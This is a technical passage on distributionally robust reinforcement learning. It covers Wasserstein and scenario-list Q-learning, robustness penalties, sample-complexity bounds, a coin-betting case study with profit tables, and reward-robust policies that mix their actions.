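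In the robot arm example, the payoffs are again 10 on target, 0 for a drop 10 centimetres away and $-50$ over the edge at 20 centimetres, and the radius is 1 centimetre. Any $\lambda$ from 3 to 5 reaches the maximum, and this example uses 4. After a success, moving the part to the edge would do damage of 60 but incur a penalty of $20 \times 4 = 80$, so the adversary leaves the part where it is, and the target is $10 - 4 = 6$. After a drop, moving the part the last 10 centimetres does damage of 50 for a penalty of 40, so the adversary moves it, and the target is $-50 + 40 - 4 = -14$. The average over nominal samples is $0.9 \times 6 - 0.1 \times 14 = 4$, which equals the worst-case payoff found earlier by moving the probability directly.

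In each update, the learner therefore finds the best $\lambda$ for the current table, draws a next state from the nominal model, and moves the entry towards the adjusted target. Finding $\lambda$ requires the nominal probabilities, a distance, and the rewards for next states that the learner has not visited, so the method does not learn from experience alone, despite its name. A designer who has all this information could also run robust value iteration.

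Neufeld and Sester also bound how much the caution can cost. When the true model lies in the ball, the best return available in it exceeds the robust learner's worst-case score by at most

$$\frac{2 L_r\,\delta\,(1+\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_P)}.$$

Here $L_r$ measures how sharply rewards can change between neighbouring states and actions, $L_P$ does the same for the next-state distribution, and $\gamma L_P$ must be below 1. The nominal model also lies in the ball, so the bound also applies to the nominal performance lost by training for robustness. The bound shrinks in proportion to the radius, but it is much less informative when $\gamma$ is close to 1. If the next state depends on neither the current state nor the action, $L_P$ is 0 and the factor multiplying $L_r\delta$ is about 5.3 at $\gamma = 0.45$, the discount factor in the paper's experiments, and 78 at $\gamma = 0.95$.

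### Learning from a list of scenarios

When the uncertainty set is a list of scenarios, the learner can keep a running estimate for each one. *Q-Learning Under Finite Model Uncertainty* (Sester and Decker, 2026) gives the learner one simulator per scenario. For the current state and action, the learner uses past samples to estimate which scenario gives the lowest reward plus discounted next value. It then draws a fresh transition from every simulator. It updates the Q-value with the draw from the selected scenario and uses all the draws to improve the estimates for the next selection.

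The learner needs neither the transition probabilities nor the reward function, but observations from the real environment alone cannot replace the simulators. Each update also takes more computation as the number of scenarios grows. In one test, a million updates took 0.27 seconds with 2 scenarios and 1.33 seconds with 11.

The rule selects a scenario separately for each state and action, and it may select a different one on the next visit. This makes the uncertainty set rectangular, which can make the agent too cautious even when the designer wrote each scenario as one consistent model. Adding every average of the listed distributions to the set would not change the result, because an average of expected values is never below the lowest of them.

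All three of the methods that use a learning rate converge to their own robust Q-values under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The learner must keep visiting every state and action, and the learning rate must shrink, but not so fast that learning stops early. Sester and Decker add a bound that holds at any finite time:

$$\text{largest error in the table} \;\le\; \frac{R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{C\,e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

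$R$ measures how far the table is from solving the worst-case Bellman equation for the estimated scenarios, and the learner can compute it. $C$ is the size of the largest reward, and $e$ shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits to the least-visited pair. The bound helps a designer tell whether error comes from an unfinished calculation or too little data, but it is very loose. With three states, two actions, two scenarios, rewards no larger than 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound requires about 90 million visits to every pair to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, even if $R$ is zero. On a betting game with 11 states and $\gamma = 0.95$, a million updates in total were enough to bring the average error below 0.1.

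### Robustness as a penalty

Some robust learners are slow because they solve an optimisation problem at every update. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) shows that for certain uncertainty sets, the learner can instead subtract a penalty from the ordinary target. This is regularisation, a machine-learning technique that adds a term to the objective to discourage extreme solutions.

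The simplest case is a single decision with uncertain rewards. Action $a$ has nominal reward $\hat r(a)$ and true reward $\hat r(a) + e(a)$, and the designer assumes that the squares of the errors add up to at most $\delta^2$. A policy that takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ then has an expected reward of

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a) + \sum_a \pi(a)\,e(a).$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the second sum can't be lower than $-\delta\lVert\pi\rVert$, where $\lVert\pi\rVert$ is the square root of $\sum_a \pi(a)^2$. The adversary reaches this limit by choosing $e(a) = -\delta\,\pi(a)/\lVert\pi\rVert$. The worst-case reward is therefore

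$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a) - \delta\lVert\pi\rVert.$$

This expression contains the nominal reward and a penalty, and no longer includes an adversary. The norm $\lVert\pi\rVert$ is 1 if the policy always takes the same action and about 0.71 if it divides its choices evenly between two, so the penalty is smaller when the policy spreads the risk.

Suppose the nominal rewards are 6 and 5 and $\delta$ is 2. Always taking the first action scores 6 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. The best robust policy takes that action about 69% of the time and scores 5.69 and 4.18, respectively. It therefore loses 0.31 in the nominal model and gains 0.18 in the worst case.

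Derman and colleagues prove the same equivalence for problems with many steps, with one such penalty in each state. If the transition probabilities are also uncertain, there is a second penalty, which grows with the size of the state values. Many reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for random action choices, measured by entropy. By this equivalence, the bonus protects against a particular set of reward errors, but it does not by itself protect against errors in the transition probabilities.

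For Q-learning, they let the errors vary separately for each state and action. The target is then

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \delta_r - \gamma\,\delta_P \lVert v \rVert,$$

where $\delta_r$ and $\delta_P$ are the radii for rewards and transitions and $\lVert v\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared state values. The learner needs only these radii and transitions from the nominal environment. On a 10-by-10 grid, one update took about 8 microseconds, against 1 for ordinary Q-learning. An earlier robust version by Roy and colleagues, which solves a linear program at every update, took about 30,000.

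If every state and action has the same radii, the formula gives the same penalty everywhere. In a task that never ends, this penalty lowers all Q-values equally and leaves their order unchanged, so the robust learner follows the same policy as the ordinary one. To change what the agent does, the designer has to make the radii larger where they know less.

In the grid experiment, a rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks, and both radii were 0.01. When the experimenters made the rover's movements more random than in training, the penalised learner did about as well as the slow robust one, and both were less sensitive to the change than the ordinary learner. Because episodes in this experiment end, an equal penalty at each step can change the rover's route. But by itself, such a penalty favours shorter routes, which are riskier here, so it is unclear how the penalty would have produced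 the improvement.

The uncertainty set behind the penalty can also include altered transition functions whose probabilities do not add up to 1. Kumar and colleagues corrected this and obtained less cautious policies, but their method needs more computation. The convergence proof for the general method holds only for small radii. For example, with 100 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta_P$ has to stay below about 0.011.

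### The minimum of noisy estimates

So far the caution has come from the set that the designer chose. A learner that estimates several models from data and takes the lowest result adds more caution. Random error pushes some estimates up and others down, and the lowest tends to be one that was pushed down, so on average it is below the true minimum.

Sester and Decker measured the effect in a choice between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.10. The risky action gives 1 if it succeeds and $-1$ if it fails, and its chance of success is 0.60 in one scenario and 0.61 in the other. The risky action's true worst-case value is $2 \times 0.60 - 1 = 0.20$, so a robust agent should choose it. Choosing the safe action instead lowers the worst-case value by 0.10.

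The learner has to estimate these chances from samples. After one sample from each scenario, the lower estimate is a success only if both samples succeed, which happens 37% of the time, so the estimated worst case averages $-0.27$. After 20 samples from each, it averages about 0.09, still just below the safe payoff. Adding more scenarios lowers the estimate further, even when they are all equally good. With ten scenarios, each with a success chance of 0.60, the estimated worst case after 20 samples from each averages about $-0.14$.

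The planner acts on the lower of the two estimated success rates. With 20 samples per scenario, it takes the risky action only if both scenarios show at least 12 successes. One scenario reaches 12 about 60% of the time and the other about 63%, but both do so together only 38% of the time. The planner therefore wrongly chooses the safe action in 62% of cases, and its expected loss is 0.062.

Robust Q-learning had an expected loss of only 0.039. It uses past samples to select the apparently worse scenario, but updates its estimate with a fresh draw from that scenario, so the bad luck that led to the selection doesn't count a second time. The expected value of the fresh draw is never below the true worst case. Sester and Decker prove that, with a learning rate of $1/n$ at the $n$th update, Q-learning has the lower expected loss at every sample size whenever the risky action is truly the right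 choice.

| Samples per scenario | Q-learning, rate $1/n$ | Q-learning, rate $n^{-0.6}$ | Planning on the estimates | Planning with split samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.039 | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.012 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |

Q-learning's advantage over planning depends on the learning rate. At $n^{-0.6}$, a common choice that gives recent samples more weight, the estimate keeps fluctuating, and Q-learning does worse than planning from 200 samples onward. A planner can also remove most of the bias by selecting the worse scenario on half of the data and evaluating it on the other half, which cuts its loss from 0.062 to 0.041 at 20 samples.

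The bias helps when the safe action is the right one. Sester and Decker lowered the second success chance from 0.61 to 0.45, which makes the worst-case value of the risky action $-0.10$. Taking it now loses 0.20. After 20 samples, planning had an expected loss of 0.016 and Q-learning 0.056, so the planner took the wrong action about 8% of the time and Q-learning 28%. In the first test, Q-learning's mean squared error was slightly larger than the planner's, but its errors favoured the risky action, which happened to be correct.

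Collecting more samples for the same scenarios reduces caution due to noise but not caution due to the uncertainty set, which makes it possible to tell the two apart.

### How many samples a robust policy needs

A robust policy has to do well in many models at once. Whether it needs more data than an ordinary policy depends on the type of set those models form. Chen and colleagues present results for a designer who can sample the nominal model at any state and action, estimates it from those samples and then plans. Let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions. The goal is a policy whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, where the score is nominal for the ordinary learner and worst-case for the robust one. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total numbers of samples are as follows.

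| Learner | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Robust, total variation | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\,\delta\}\,\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Robust, chi-squared | at least $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\Bigl(1+\dfrac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\Bigr)$ |

The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability one must move to turn one distribution into the other. The chi-squared divergence takes the squared change in each outcome's probability, divides it by that outcome's nominal probability, and adds up the results, so a change to a rare outcome counts more than an equal change to a common one.

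With a total variation uncertainty set, learning a robust policy never takes more samples than learning an ordinary one and can take far fewer. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a radius of 0.2, the formula for the number of samples gives a twentieth of the ordinary number. With a chi-squared set of the same nominal radius, learning a robust policy takes at least 21 times the ordinary number, and the best guarantee for a known method requires about 46 times.

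The saving under total variation comes from a smaller spread in the state values, which makes them easier to estimate. At every step, the adversary can move a fifth of the probability to the worst state, so a good state has less of an advantage over a bad one. With rewards between 0 and 1, state values can differ by as much as 100 in the ordinary problem, but by at most $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.8)$, or about 4.8, in the robust problem.

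The chi-squared set requires more samples because its shape depends on the probabilities the learner must estimate. Suppose a disaster has a nominal probability of 0.01, but the learner estimates it as 0.02. With a total variation radius of 0.2, the worst-case probability is 0.21 under the true nominal model and 0.22 under the estimate, so the error stays at 0.01. With a chi-squared radius of 0.2, the worst-case probabilities are about 0.055 and 0.083, so the error nearly triples.

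At the same radius, the total variation set makes the learner more cautious than the chi-squared set, because it lets the adversary raise a 1% risk to 21% rather than 5.5%. The total variation set needs less data, but a designer who chooses it for that reason may get worse nominal performance.

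## A betting game that shows what each margin costs and buys

In a game that Neufeld and Sester use to test their robust learner, an agent counts the heads in ten coin tosses. It then bets that the next count will be higher or that it will be lower, or it abstains. If it bets, it gains 1 when the bet is correct and loses 1 when the bet is wrong or the counts tie. The next bet is then made against the new count.

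In the nominal model the coins are fair. Bets don't affect the coins, so an ordinary learner only has to consider the next round when it chooses a bet. After 3 heads, for example, the next count is higher with probability 0.828, and a bet on "higher" earns $2 \times 0.828 - 1 = 0.656$ on average. After 5 heads, the next count is higher or lower with probability 0.377 each, so both bets lose money on average and the agent abstains.

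Neufeld and Sester trained one ordinary learner and three robust ones for 50,000 steps each. The robust learners use a Wasserstein ball around the fair-coin distribution of head counts, where distance is the amount of probability moved times the number of counts it moves.

| Policy | Bets higher after | Abstains after | Bets lower after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–4 heads | 5 | 6–10 |
| Robust, radius 0.5 | 0–2 | 3–7 | 8–10 |
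| Robust, radius 1 | 0–1 | 2–8 | 9–10 |
| Robust, radius 2 | never | 0–10 | never |

As the radius grows, the agent abstains at more head counts, starting from the middle, until it stops betting altogether. At radius 2, it declines to bet on "higher" even after 0 heads, although that bet would win 1,023 times out of 1,024 with fair coins.

### Finding the worst case by hand

Readers can check the table by hand, at first ignoring everything after the next round. With fair coins, a bet on "higher" after 2 heads wins with probability 0.945. At a radius of 1, the adversary has a budget of 1 and tries to spoil as many wins as it can. Turning a win into a tie uses the least budget, so the adversary moves probability down to 2 heads, starting with the nearest winning counts.

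| Next count | Probability with fair coins | Cost per unit moved to 2 | Probability moved | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.117 | 1 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 0.205 | 2 | 0.205 | 0.410 |
| 5 | 0.246 | 3 | 0.158 | 0.473 |

The adversary's budget runs out partway through the fives, after it has moved 0.480 in total. This leaves a winning probability of about 0.465 and an expected payoff of $-0.07$. Abstaining pays 0, so the robust learner abstains.

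After 1 head, the adversary has to move outcomes one step further, down to 1, to spoil a win. The same budget therefore lowers the chance of winning by only 0.393, from 0.989 to 0.596. The worst-case payoff is still positive, at 0.19, so the bet is still worth taking.

The same arithmetic gives the radius at which each bet stops being worth making. Bets on "lower" after 6 to 10 heads mirror these.

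| Last count | Chance that "higher" wins, fair coins | Radius at which the worst-case payoff reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.623 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.828 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.989 | 1.39 |
| 0 | 0.999 | 1.88 |

These thresholds reproduce all three robust policies. They also show that a high chance of winning helps little. Going from 2 heads to 0 raises the chance of winning by only five percentage points but doubles the radius the bet can withstand. The radius doubles because the adversary has to move the probability two counts further.

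Leaving out later rounds does no harm here. It can't make a bet look better than it is, because an adversary that also spoils future rounds must do so from the same budget. It could make a bet look worse, but at radius 1 the adversary needs only 0.023 of its budget to keep the next count from being 0, 1, 9 or 10, the only counts after which this agent bets. That leaves 0.977, which is more than the 0.90 needed to spoil the bet after 2 heads. At radius 2 the agent never bets, so later rounds are worth nothing and leaving them out has no effect.

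### Profits when the coins are not fair

Neufeld and Sester then played 100,000 rounds with each policy, using coins with various chances of landing heads.

| Chance of heads | Ordinary | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −31,386 | −24,728 | −8,174 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −18,438 | 4,554 | 15,201 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1,567 | 16,491 | 11,091 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 22,892 | 13,323 | 4,387 | 0 |
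| 0.5 | 35,082 | 9,920 | 2,050 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 22,956 | 13,170 | 4,373 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −656 | 16,825 | 11,139 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −18,374 | 4,451 | 15,276 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −31,091 | −24,427 | −7,611 | 0 |

The game is symmetric, so differences between 0.3 and 0.7, or between 0.2 and 0.8, are luck.

With fair coins, the robust policies earn 25,162, 33,032 and 35,082 less than the ordinary policy, or 72%, 94% and 100% of its profit. They earn less because they skip bets, not because they make bad ones. The radius-1 policy wins 99% of its bets but bets in only about 2% of rounds, because fair coins rarely produce 0, 1, 9 or 10 heads. The ordinary policy earns less than half as much per bet but bets in 75% of rounds.

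When the probability of heads is 0.2, the average count is 2, but the ordinary policy still bets "higher" after 2, 3 and 4 heads. After 3 heads, that bet now wins only 12% of the time. The radius-1 policy skips those rounds and bets "higher" after 0 or 1 head, when it is still the right bet. Counts that low now occur in 38% of rounds, so this policy, which rarely bet with fair coins, bets often. It finishes 33,639 ahead of the ordinary policy, compared with 22,992 for the radius-0.5 policy and 18,438 for the agent that never plays.

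### Price and protection

The fair-coin differences are the profit given up for robustness over 100,000 rounds. The gains at 0.2 are not strictly protection, because none of these three uncertainty sets includes ten coins with a 0.2 probability of heads. The hand calculation gives the true figures for a single round with the last count drawn from fair coins.

| Radius | Ordinary, nominal | Robust, nominal | Ordinary, worst case | Robust, worst case | Price | Protection |
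|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.099 | −0.181 | 0.035 | 0.255 | 0.217 |
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.021 | −0.470 | 0.005 | 0.333 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0 | −0.699 | 0 | 0.354 | 0.699 |

At radius 0.5, the margin lowers nominal performance by more than it improves the worst case. At radius 2, the robust policy's worst-case advantage over the ordinary policy is twice its nominal loss, but that advantage is larger only because a stronger adversary does more damage to the ordinary policy. The robust policy's own worst case is no better than at radius 0.5.

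The trade-off also varies widely with the number of heads, which the averages don't show. At radius 1, abstaining after 4 heads gives up a nominal payoff of 0.246 to avoid a worst case of −0.885, which many designers would accept. Abstaining after 2 heads gives up 0.891 to avoid a worst case of only −0.069. The worst-case criterion requires abstaining in both cases because the bet's worst payoff is below zero.

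### What the ball contains besides biased coins

Neufeld and Sester show that the distance between ten fair coins and ten coins with chance of heads $p$ is $10 \times |0.5 - p|$, the difference between the average numbers of heads. A radius of 1 therefore covers values of $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6. The radius-1 policy is meant to guard against coins in this range, yet at all three tested values, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it earns far less than the ordinary policy, by between 18,500 and 33,000.

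The guarantee is still correct, because the ball also contains distributions that no set of ten independent coins could produce. (Neufeld and Sester mention in a footnote that it contains more than binomial distributions.) After 2 heads, the adversary chooses one of these against the bet. It gives exactly 2 heads 52% of the time and never gives 3 or 4. It averages 4 heads, as coins with a bias of 0.4 would, but with those coins the bet would win 83% of the time instead of 47%. After 3 heads, the adversary switches to a distribution concentrated on 3, so the robust agent is preparing for coins that tend to repeat their last count.

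To see how much of the caution comes from these strange distributions, suppose first that the coins have one fixed bias, somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Among policies that look only at the last count, the ordinary one already has the highest worst-case average profit per round, so requiring robustness to this kind of bias changes neither the policy nor its profit. At a bias of 0.4, betting "higher" after 4 heads is a bad bet, but betting "lower" after 6 heads is a good one, and together they make a small profit. At 0.6, the two bets swap roles.

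If the adversary can pick a new bias from the same range after each count, as a rectangular set allows, it can use 0.4 after 4 heads and 0.6 after 6 heads. Both bets then lose, so the agent abstains after 4, 5 and 6 heads. Its average profit with fair coins falls from 0.354 to 0.253 per round. Admitting every distribution in the ball widens the abstention band to 2–8 heads and cuts the profit to 0.021. Letting the bias change with the count therefore accounts for about 0.10 of the lost profit, and admitting distributions that are not ten coins with a common bias accounts for another 0.23.

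The large measured gains come from outside the ball. Neufeld and Sester attribute the results to coverage, since a larger radius includes more of the coins they tested. But the radius-1 policy does best at 0.2 and 0.8, which are three times as far from the centre as the edge of its ball, because betting only after extreme counts happens to suit strongly biased coins. The theory does not guarantee these gains, and at 0.1 the same policy loses 8,174.

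Radius 2 covers the biases 0.3 and 0.7, where the ordinary policy loses an average of about 0.01 per round, calculated exactly. Refusing to play avoids that loss at the edge of the range but gives up 0.354 per round in the middle.

### Scenario lists in place of a ball

A designer who is worried about biased coins can list the possible biases. Sester and Decker, in the November 2026 version of their paper, compare each of two such lists with the smallest Wasserstein ball around the fair-coin distribution that contains it. The ball has radius 1 when the listed probabilities of heads are 0.5 and 0.6, and radius 2 when they are 0.5 and 0.3.

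The policy for the first list abstains only after 5 or 6 heads, and the policy for the second abstains after 3, 4 or 5. Otherwise, both bet as the ordinary policy does. For the two balls, Sester and Decker get the same policies as in the original experiment, although they use a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.45.

They calculated the average profit per round exactly from the binomial probabilities, so this table contains no luck.

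| Policy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.1851 | −0.0098 | 0.2311 | 0.3541 | 0.2311 | −0.0098 | −0.1851 |
| List: 0.5, 0.6 | −0.1905 | −0.0431 | 0.1567 | 0.3036 | 0.2979 | 0.1301 | −0.1028 |
| List: 0.5, 0.3 | 0.0499 | 0.2100 | 0.2473 | 0.2267 | 0.1189 | −0.0519 | −0.1913 |
| Ball, radius 1 | 0.1510 | 0.1117 | 0.0442 | 0.0211 | 0.0442 | 0.1117 | 0.1510 |
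| Ball, radius 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With fair coins, the policy for the first list earns 0.3036 per round, 0.05 less than the ordinary policy, and the policy for the matching ball earns 0.0211. On the two listed coins, the list policy's lower score is 0.298, compared with 0.231 for the ordinary policy, a gain of 0.067. The policy for the second list gives up 0.127 with fair coins and raises the lower score from −0.010 to 0.210. In both cases, the gain on the coins the designer named is larger than the loss with fair coins. The policy for the radius-1 ball gives up 0.333 and gains nothing on the coins 0.5 and 0.6.

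The comparison somewhat favours the lists, because each list leans to one side, while the smallest ball that contains 0.6 also contains 0.4. If the coins favour tails, the policy for 0.5 and 0.6 does worse than the ordinary policy, earning 0.157 against 0.231 at a bias of 0.4. A designer who doesn't know which way the coins lean needs both 0.4 and 0.6 on the list, which gives the policy that abstains after 4, 5 and 6. That policy earns 0.253 with fair coins, so the list keeps most of its advantage over the ball even when it covers both sides.

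Neither approach is best everywhere. The radius-1 policy is the best of the five at 0.2 and 0.8, where the coins are off by more than either list allowed for. If the coins could be off by that much, the designer should have listed that possibility. But a designer who didn't know this was possible would have happened to do better with the ball.

Imperfect training does not explain these differences. When Sester and Decker ran their learner on lists of 2, 5 and 11 biases spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6, all 30 learned policies matched the exact solution after every count. The remaining Q-value errors were too small to change which action had the highest value.

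### The same game with other learners

Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, reached the same policies with a policy-gradient method. A policy-gradient learner stores a probability for each action, rather than a table of Q-values, and adjusts these probabilities in whatever direction raises the score. This is harder in the robust case because the worst model changes as the policy changes. Their method calculates how the worst-case score responds to a small change in the policy without tracking how the adversary's choice of model changes.

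Hafsi and colleagues played the game for 10 rounds without discounting and allowed a different policy in each round. For the ordinary learner and for radii of 0.5, 1 and 2, the most probable actions exactly matched Neufeld and Sester's table. Over 10 training runs, these actions also matched an exact worst-case calculation in every round and after every count. The abstention band is therefore a property of the uncertainty set, not of Q-learning. The replication is not wholly independent, because Hafsi and colleagues used Neufeld and Sester's code to check some of their experiments, but the exact calculation and the hand calculation above agree with it.

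When they also left out the term that carries information about later rounds back to the start, the learner chose the wrong action 62–64% of the time. This is little evidence about robustness, because without that term only the first round's choices receive any training signal. Picking at random among three actions in the other nine rounds would be enough to make about 60% of all choices wrong.

Two other groups used the game to argue against fixed uncertainty sets. In *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations* (2023), the agent doesn't know the bias and keeps receiving results from the real coins. Learners that used these results to update their beliefs earned more in the real environment than robust learners with a fixed Kullback-Leibler or Wasserstein ball. This is unsurprising, because the fixed-ball learners couldn't use the new results.

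Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained learners on coins with a 0.6 probability of heads and tested them on coins with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.9. Neither worst-case learner reached the best policy for the training coins, as expected from their objective. Han and colleagues then scored each learner by its worst result over a range of probabilities. The policy that was best in training kept its lead over the narrow range from 0.5 to 0.7, but all the learners did about equally badly over the full range.

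Neufeld and Sester conclude that a worst-case learner has an advantage only when the actual shift matches the radius it was trained with. In their results, however, the best radius was always smaller than the actual shift. Of the three radii, 0.5 did best when the coins were at a distance of 2 from fair, 1 did best at a distance of 3, and 2 did best at a distance of 4. A designer who expected a heads probability of 0.3 and set the radius to 2, so that the ball just covered those coins, would have earned nothing, while a radius of 0.5 would have earned 16,491.

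## Tracing the whole trade-off when only the rewards are uncertain

Each radius in the betting game produced one policy, and a designer who wanted something in between had to guess another radius and train again. If the designer knows the transition probabilities and doubts only the rewards, a single calculation can find every efficient compromise between nominal and worst-case performance. *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Xu, 2009) gives the shortest-path problem as an example of such a problem, with a planner who knows the road map but not the length of each link. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, in which an agent's rewards come from a model fitted to human feedback.

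### Rewards that vary independently

Suppose that the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ has the nominal value $\hat r(s,a)$ and could lie anywhere within $w(s,a)$ of it, whatever the other rewards turn out to be. Write $x(s,a)$ for the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state, counting a visit $t$ steps away as $\gamma^t$. These numbers are the policy's state-action frequencies, and its expected return is

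$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

In the three-state problem, with $p = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always takes action 1 makes 5.26 discounted visits to the start, 3.79 to the good state and 0.95 to the bad one. The agent receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves the good state and no other reward, so its return is 3.79, as before.

Frequencies are never negative, so for any policy the adversary does the most damage by setting every reward to its lowest value. Robust learning is therefore ordinary learning with the rewards $\hat r - w$. The learner can run standard Q-learning on nominal transitions, subtracting $w(s,a)$ from each reward as it arrives.

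A designer who wants a compromise can give nominal performance a weight of $\lambda$ and worst-case performance a weight of $1-\lambda$. The two sums then combine into one:

$$\lambda N(\pi) + (1-\lambda) W(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\bigl[\hat r(s,a) - (1-\lambda)\,w(s,a)\bigr].$$

This is again an ordinary problem, with each reward lowered by $1-\lambda$ times the half-width of its uncertainty interval. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the ordinary learner, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the robust one.

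For example, a courier chooses among four routes.

| Route | Nominal reward | Half-width | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Ring road | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Main road | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Back lanes | 6 | 1 | 5 |

At $\lambda = 0.8$ the adjusted rewards are 8.4, 7.7, 7.2 and 5.8, so the courier takes the motorway. At $\lambda = 0.4$ they are 5.2, 5.1, 5.6 and 5.4, so the courier takes the main road. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the back lanes have the highest adjusted reward, 5.2. The best route changes at $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\lambda = 1/3$. Moving from the motorway to the main road lowers nominal performance by 2 and raises the worst case by 2. Moving on to the back lanes lowers nominal performance by another 2 but raises the worst case by only 1.

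No value of $\lambda$ selects the ring road, because a courier who tosses a coin between the motorway and the main road does better. Both options score 9 in the nominal model, but the coin toss scores 3 in the worst case and the ring road scores 2.5. The ring road is worth considering only if the courier can't randomise.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) applies the subtraction to language models that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives a wider interval to answers that people have rarely compared with others. The standard training method makes an answer's probability grow exponentially with its estimated reward. Subtracting the half-width therefore multiplies each probability by a factor below 1, which is smaller for less certain answers, so the model needs no retraining.

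On a small grid with twice the randomness of training, the robust agent had a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for the ordinary agent, and broke 73% fewer constraints. But this test changed the transitions, which the uncertainty set treats as known, so the gain is not protection in the sense used here. With a small language model, the adjustment did not change the share of human preferences the model predicted correctly, which stayed at 0.58.

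### Rewards that rise and fall together

When each reward has its own independent interval, the adversary can set every reward to its worst value at once, but the designer often knows that this can't happen. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the designer doesn't know which is which.

An agent that always takes the same action is guaranteed no reward. If it takes the first action with probability $z$, its worst-case reward per step is the smaller of $z$ and $1-z$, which is highest at $z = 1/2$. Choosing each action with equal probability guarantees half the return of an agent that knew the right action, which at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 5 out of 10. If the two rewards could instead vary independently between 0 and 1, both could be 0, and mixing the actions would guarantee no reward either.

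The guarantee of 5 is the best possible only if the agent can't see its rewards while it works, which is common when the true reward is something like a customer's later satisfaction. If the agent sees them, it can learn from its first try, as in the three-state problem with $p$ equal to 0 or 1, and its expected return is $0.5 + 9 = 9.5$. As in that problem, the advantage disappears if the set also includes all the rewards in between, such as a reward of 0.5 for both actions.

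Rewards can also be linked across states, as in the earlier problem of the trader with two stalls. Each day in that problem ends after one choice, so the uncertain chance of rain is equivalent to a pair of linked uncertain rewards. Ignoring the link makes the trader too cautious.

Gadot and colleagues study a general form of this link, in which the adversary has one budget for the whole environment. In one version, the squares of all the reward errors add up to at most $\delta^2$. The adversary then lowers each reward in proportion to how often the agent collects it, and the worst-case return is

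$$W(\pi) = N(\pi) - \delta \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)^2}.$$

This extends the earlier penalty for a single uncertain decision, using visits in place of action probabilities. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy in a task that never ends makes a total of 10 discounted visits. If it makes them all to one state-action pair, the penalty is $10\delta$. If it spreads them evenly over 100 pairs, each pair gets 0.1 visits and the penalty is $\delta$. Independent intervals with a half-width of $\delta$ would give both policies a penalty of $10\delta$.

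When reward errors in all states share one budget, a robust agent spreads its visits over the whole environment, as far as the nominal rewards make this worthwhile. In *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022), the errors share a budget only within each state, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to spread its visits across states.

Gadot and colleagues compared the two kinds of budget by drawing 1,000 reward functions with correlated errors and averaging the worst 5% of returns. Policies trained with one shared budget had the higher average. Their average also varied less with the chosen radius, which is useful because the designer rarely knows the right radius.

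### Why choosing the highest Q-value fails

A learner that always takes the action with the highest Q-value ends up with a policy that takes one action per state. In the one-state example, every such policy guarantees nothing, so the learner can't find the equal mix however long it trains.

The details depend on how the learner models the adversary. The robust update described earlier takes a separate minimum for each action, so here it assumes that both rewards are 0. Both Q-values then fall to 0, although a return of 5 is available. Suppose instead that the adversary must keep the two rewards linked and responds to the learner's current policy. While the learner takes the first action, the adversary gives the reward to the second. The second action's Q-value rises until the learner switches, and then the adversary switches too. Over many switches the learner may take each action about half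 the time, but its policy at any moment is still deterministic.

Even the correct Q-values would not be enough for the learner to find the equal mix. Against that mix, the adversary can do no better than give both actions a reward of 0.5, so both have a Q-value of 5. The learner can't determine from this tie whether to mix equally or, say, nine to one. If it breaks the tie by always choosing the first action, its worst-case return drops from 5 to 0.

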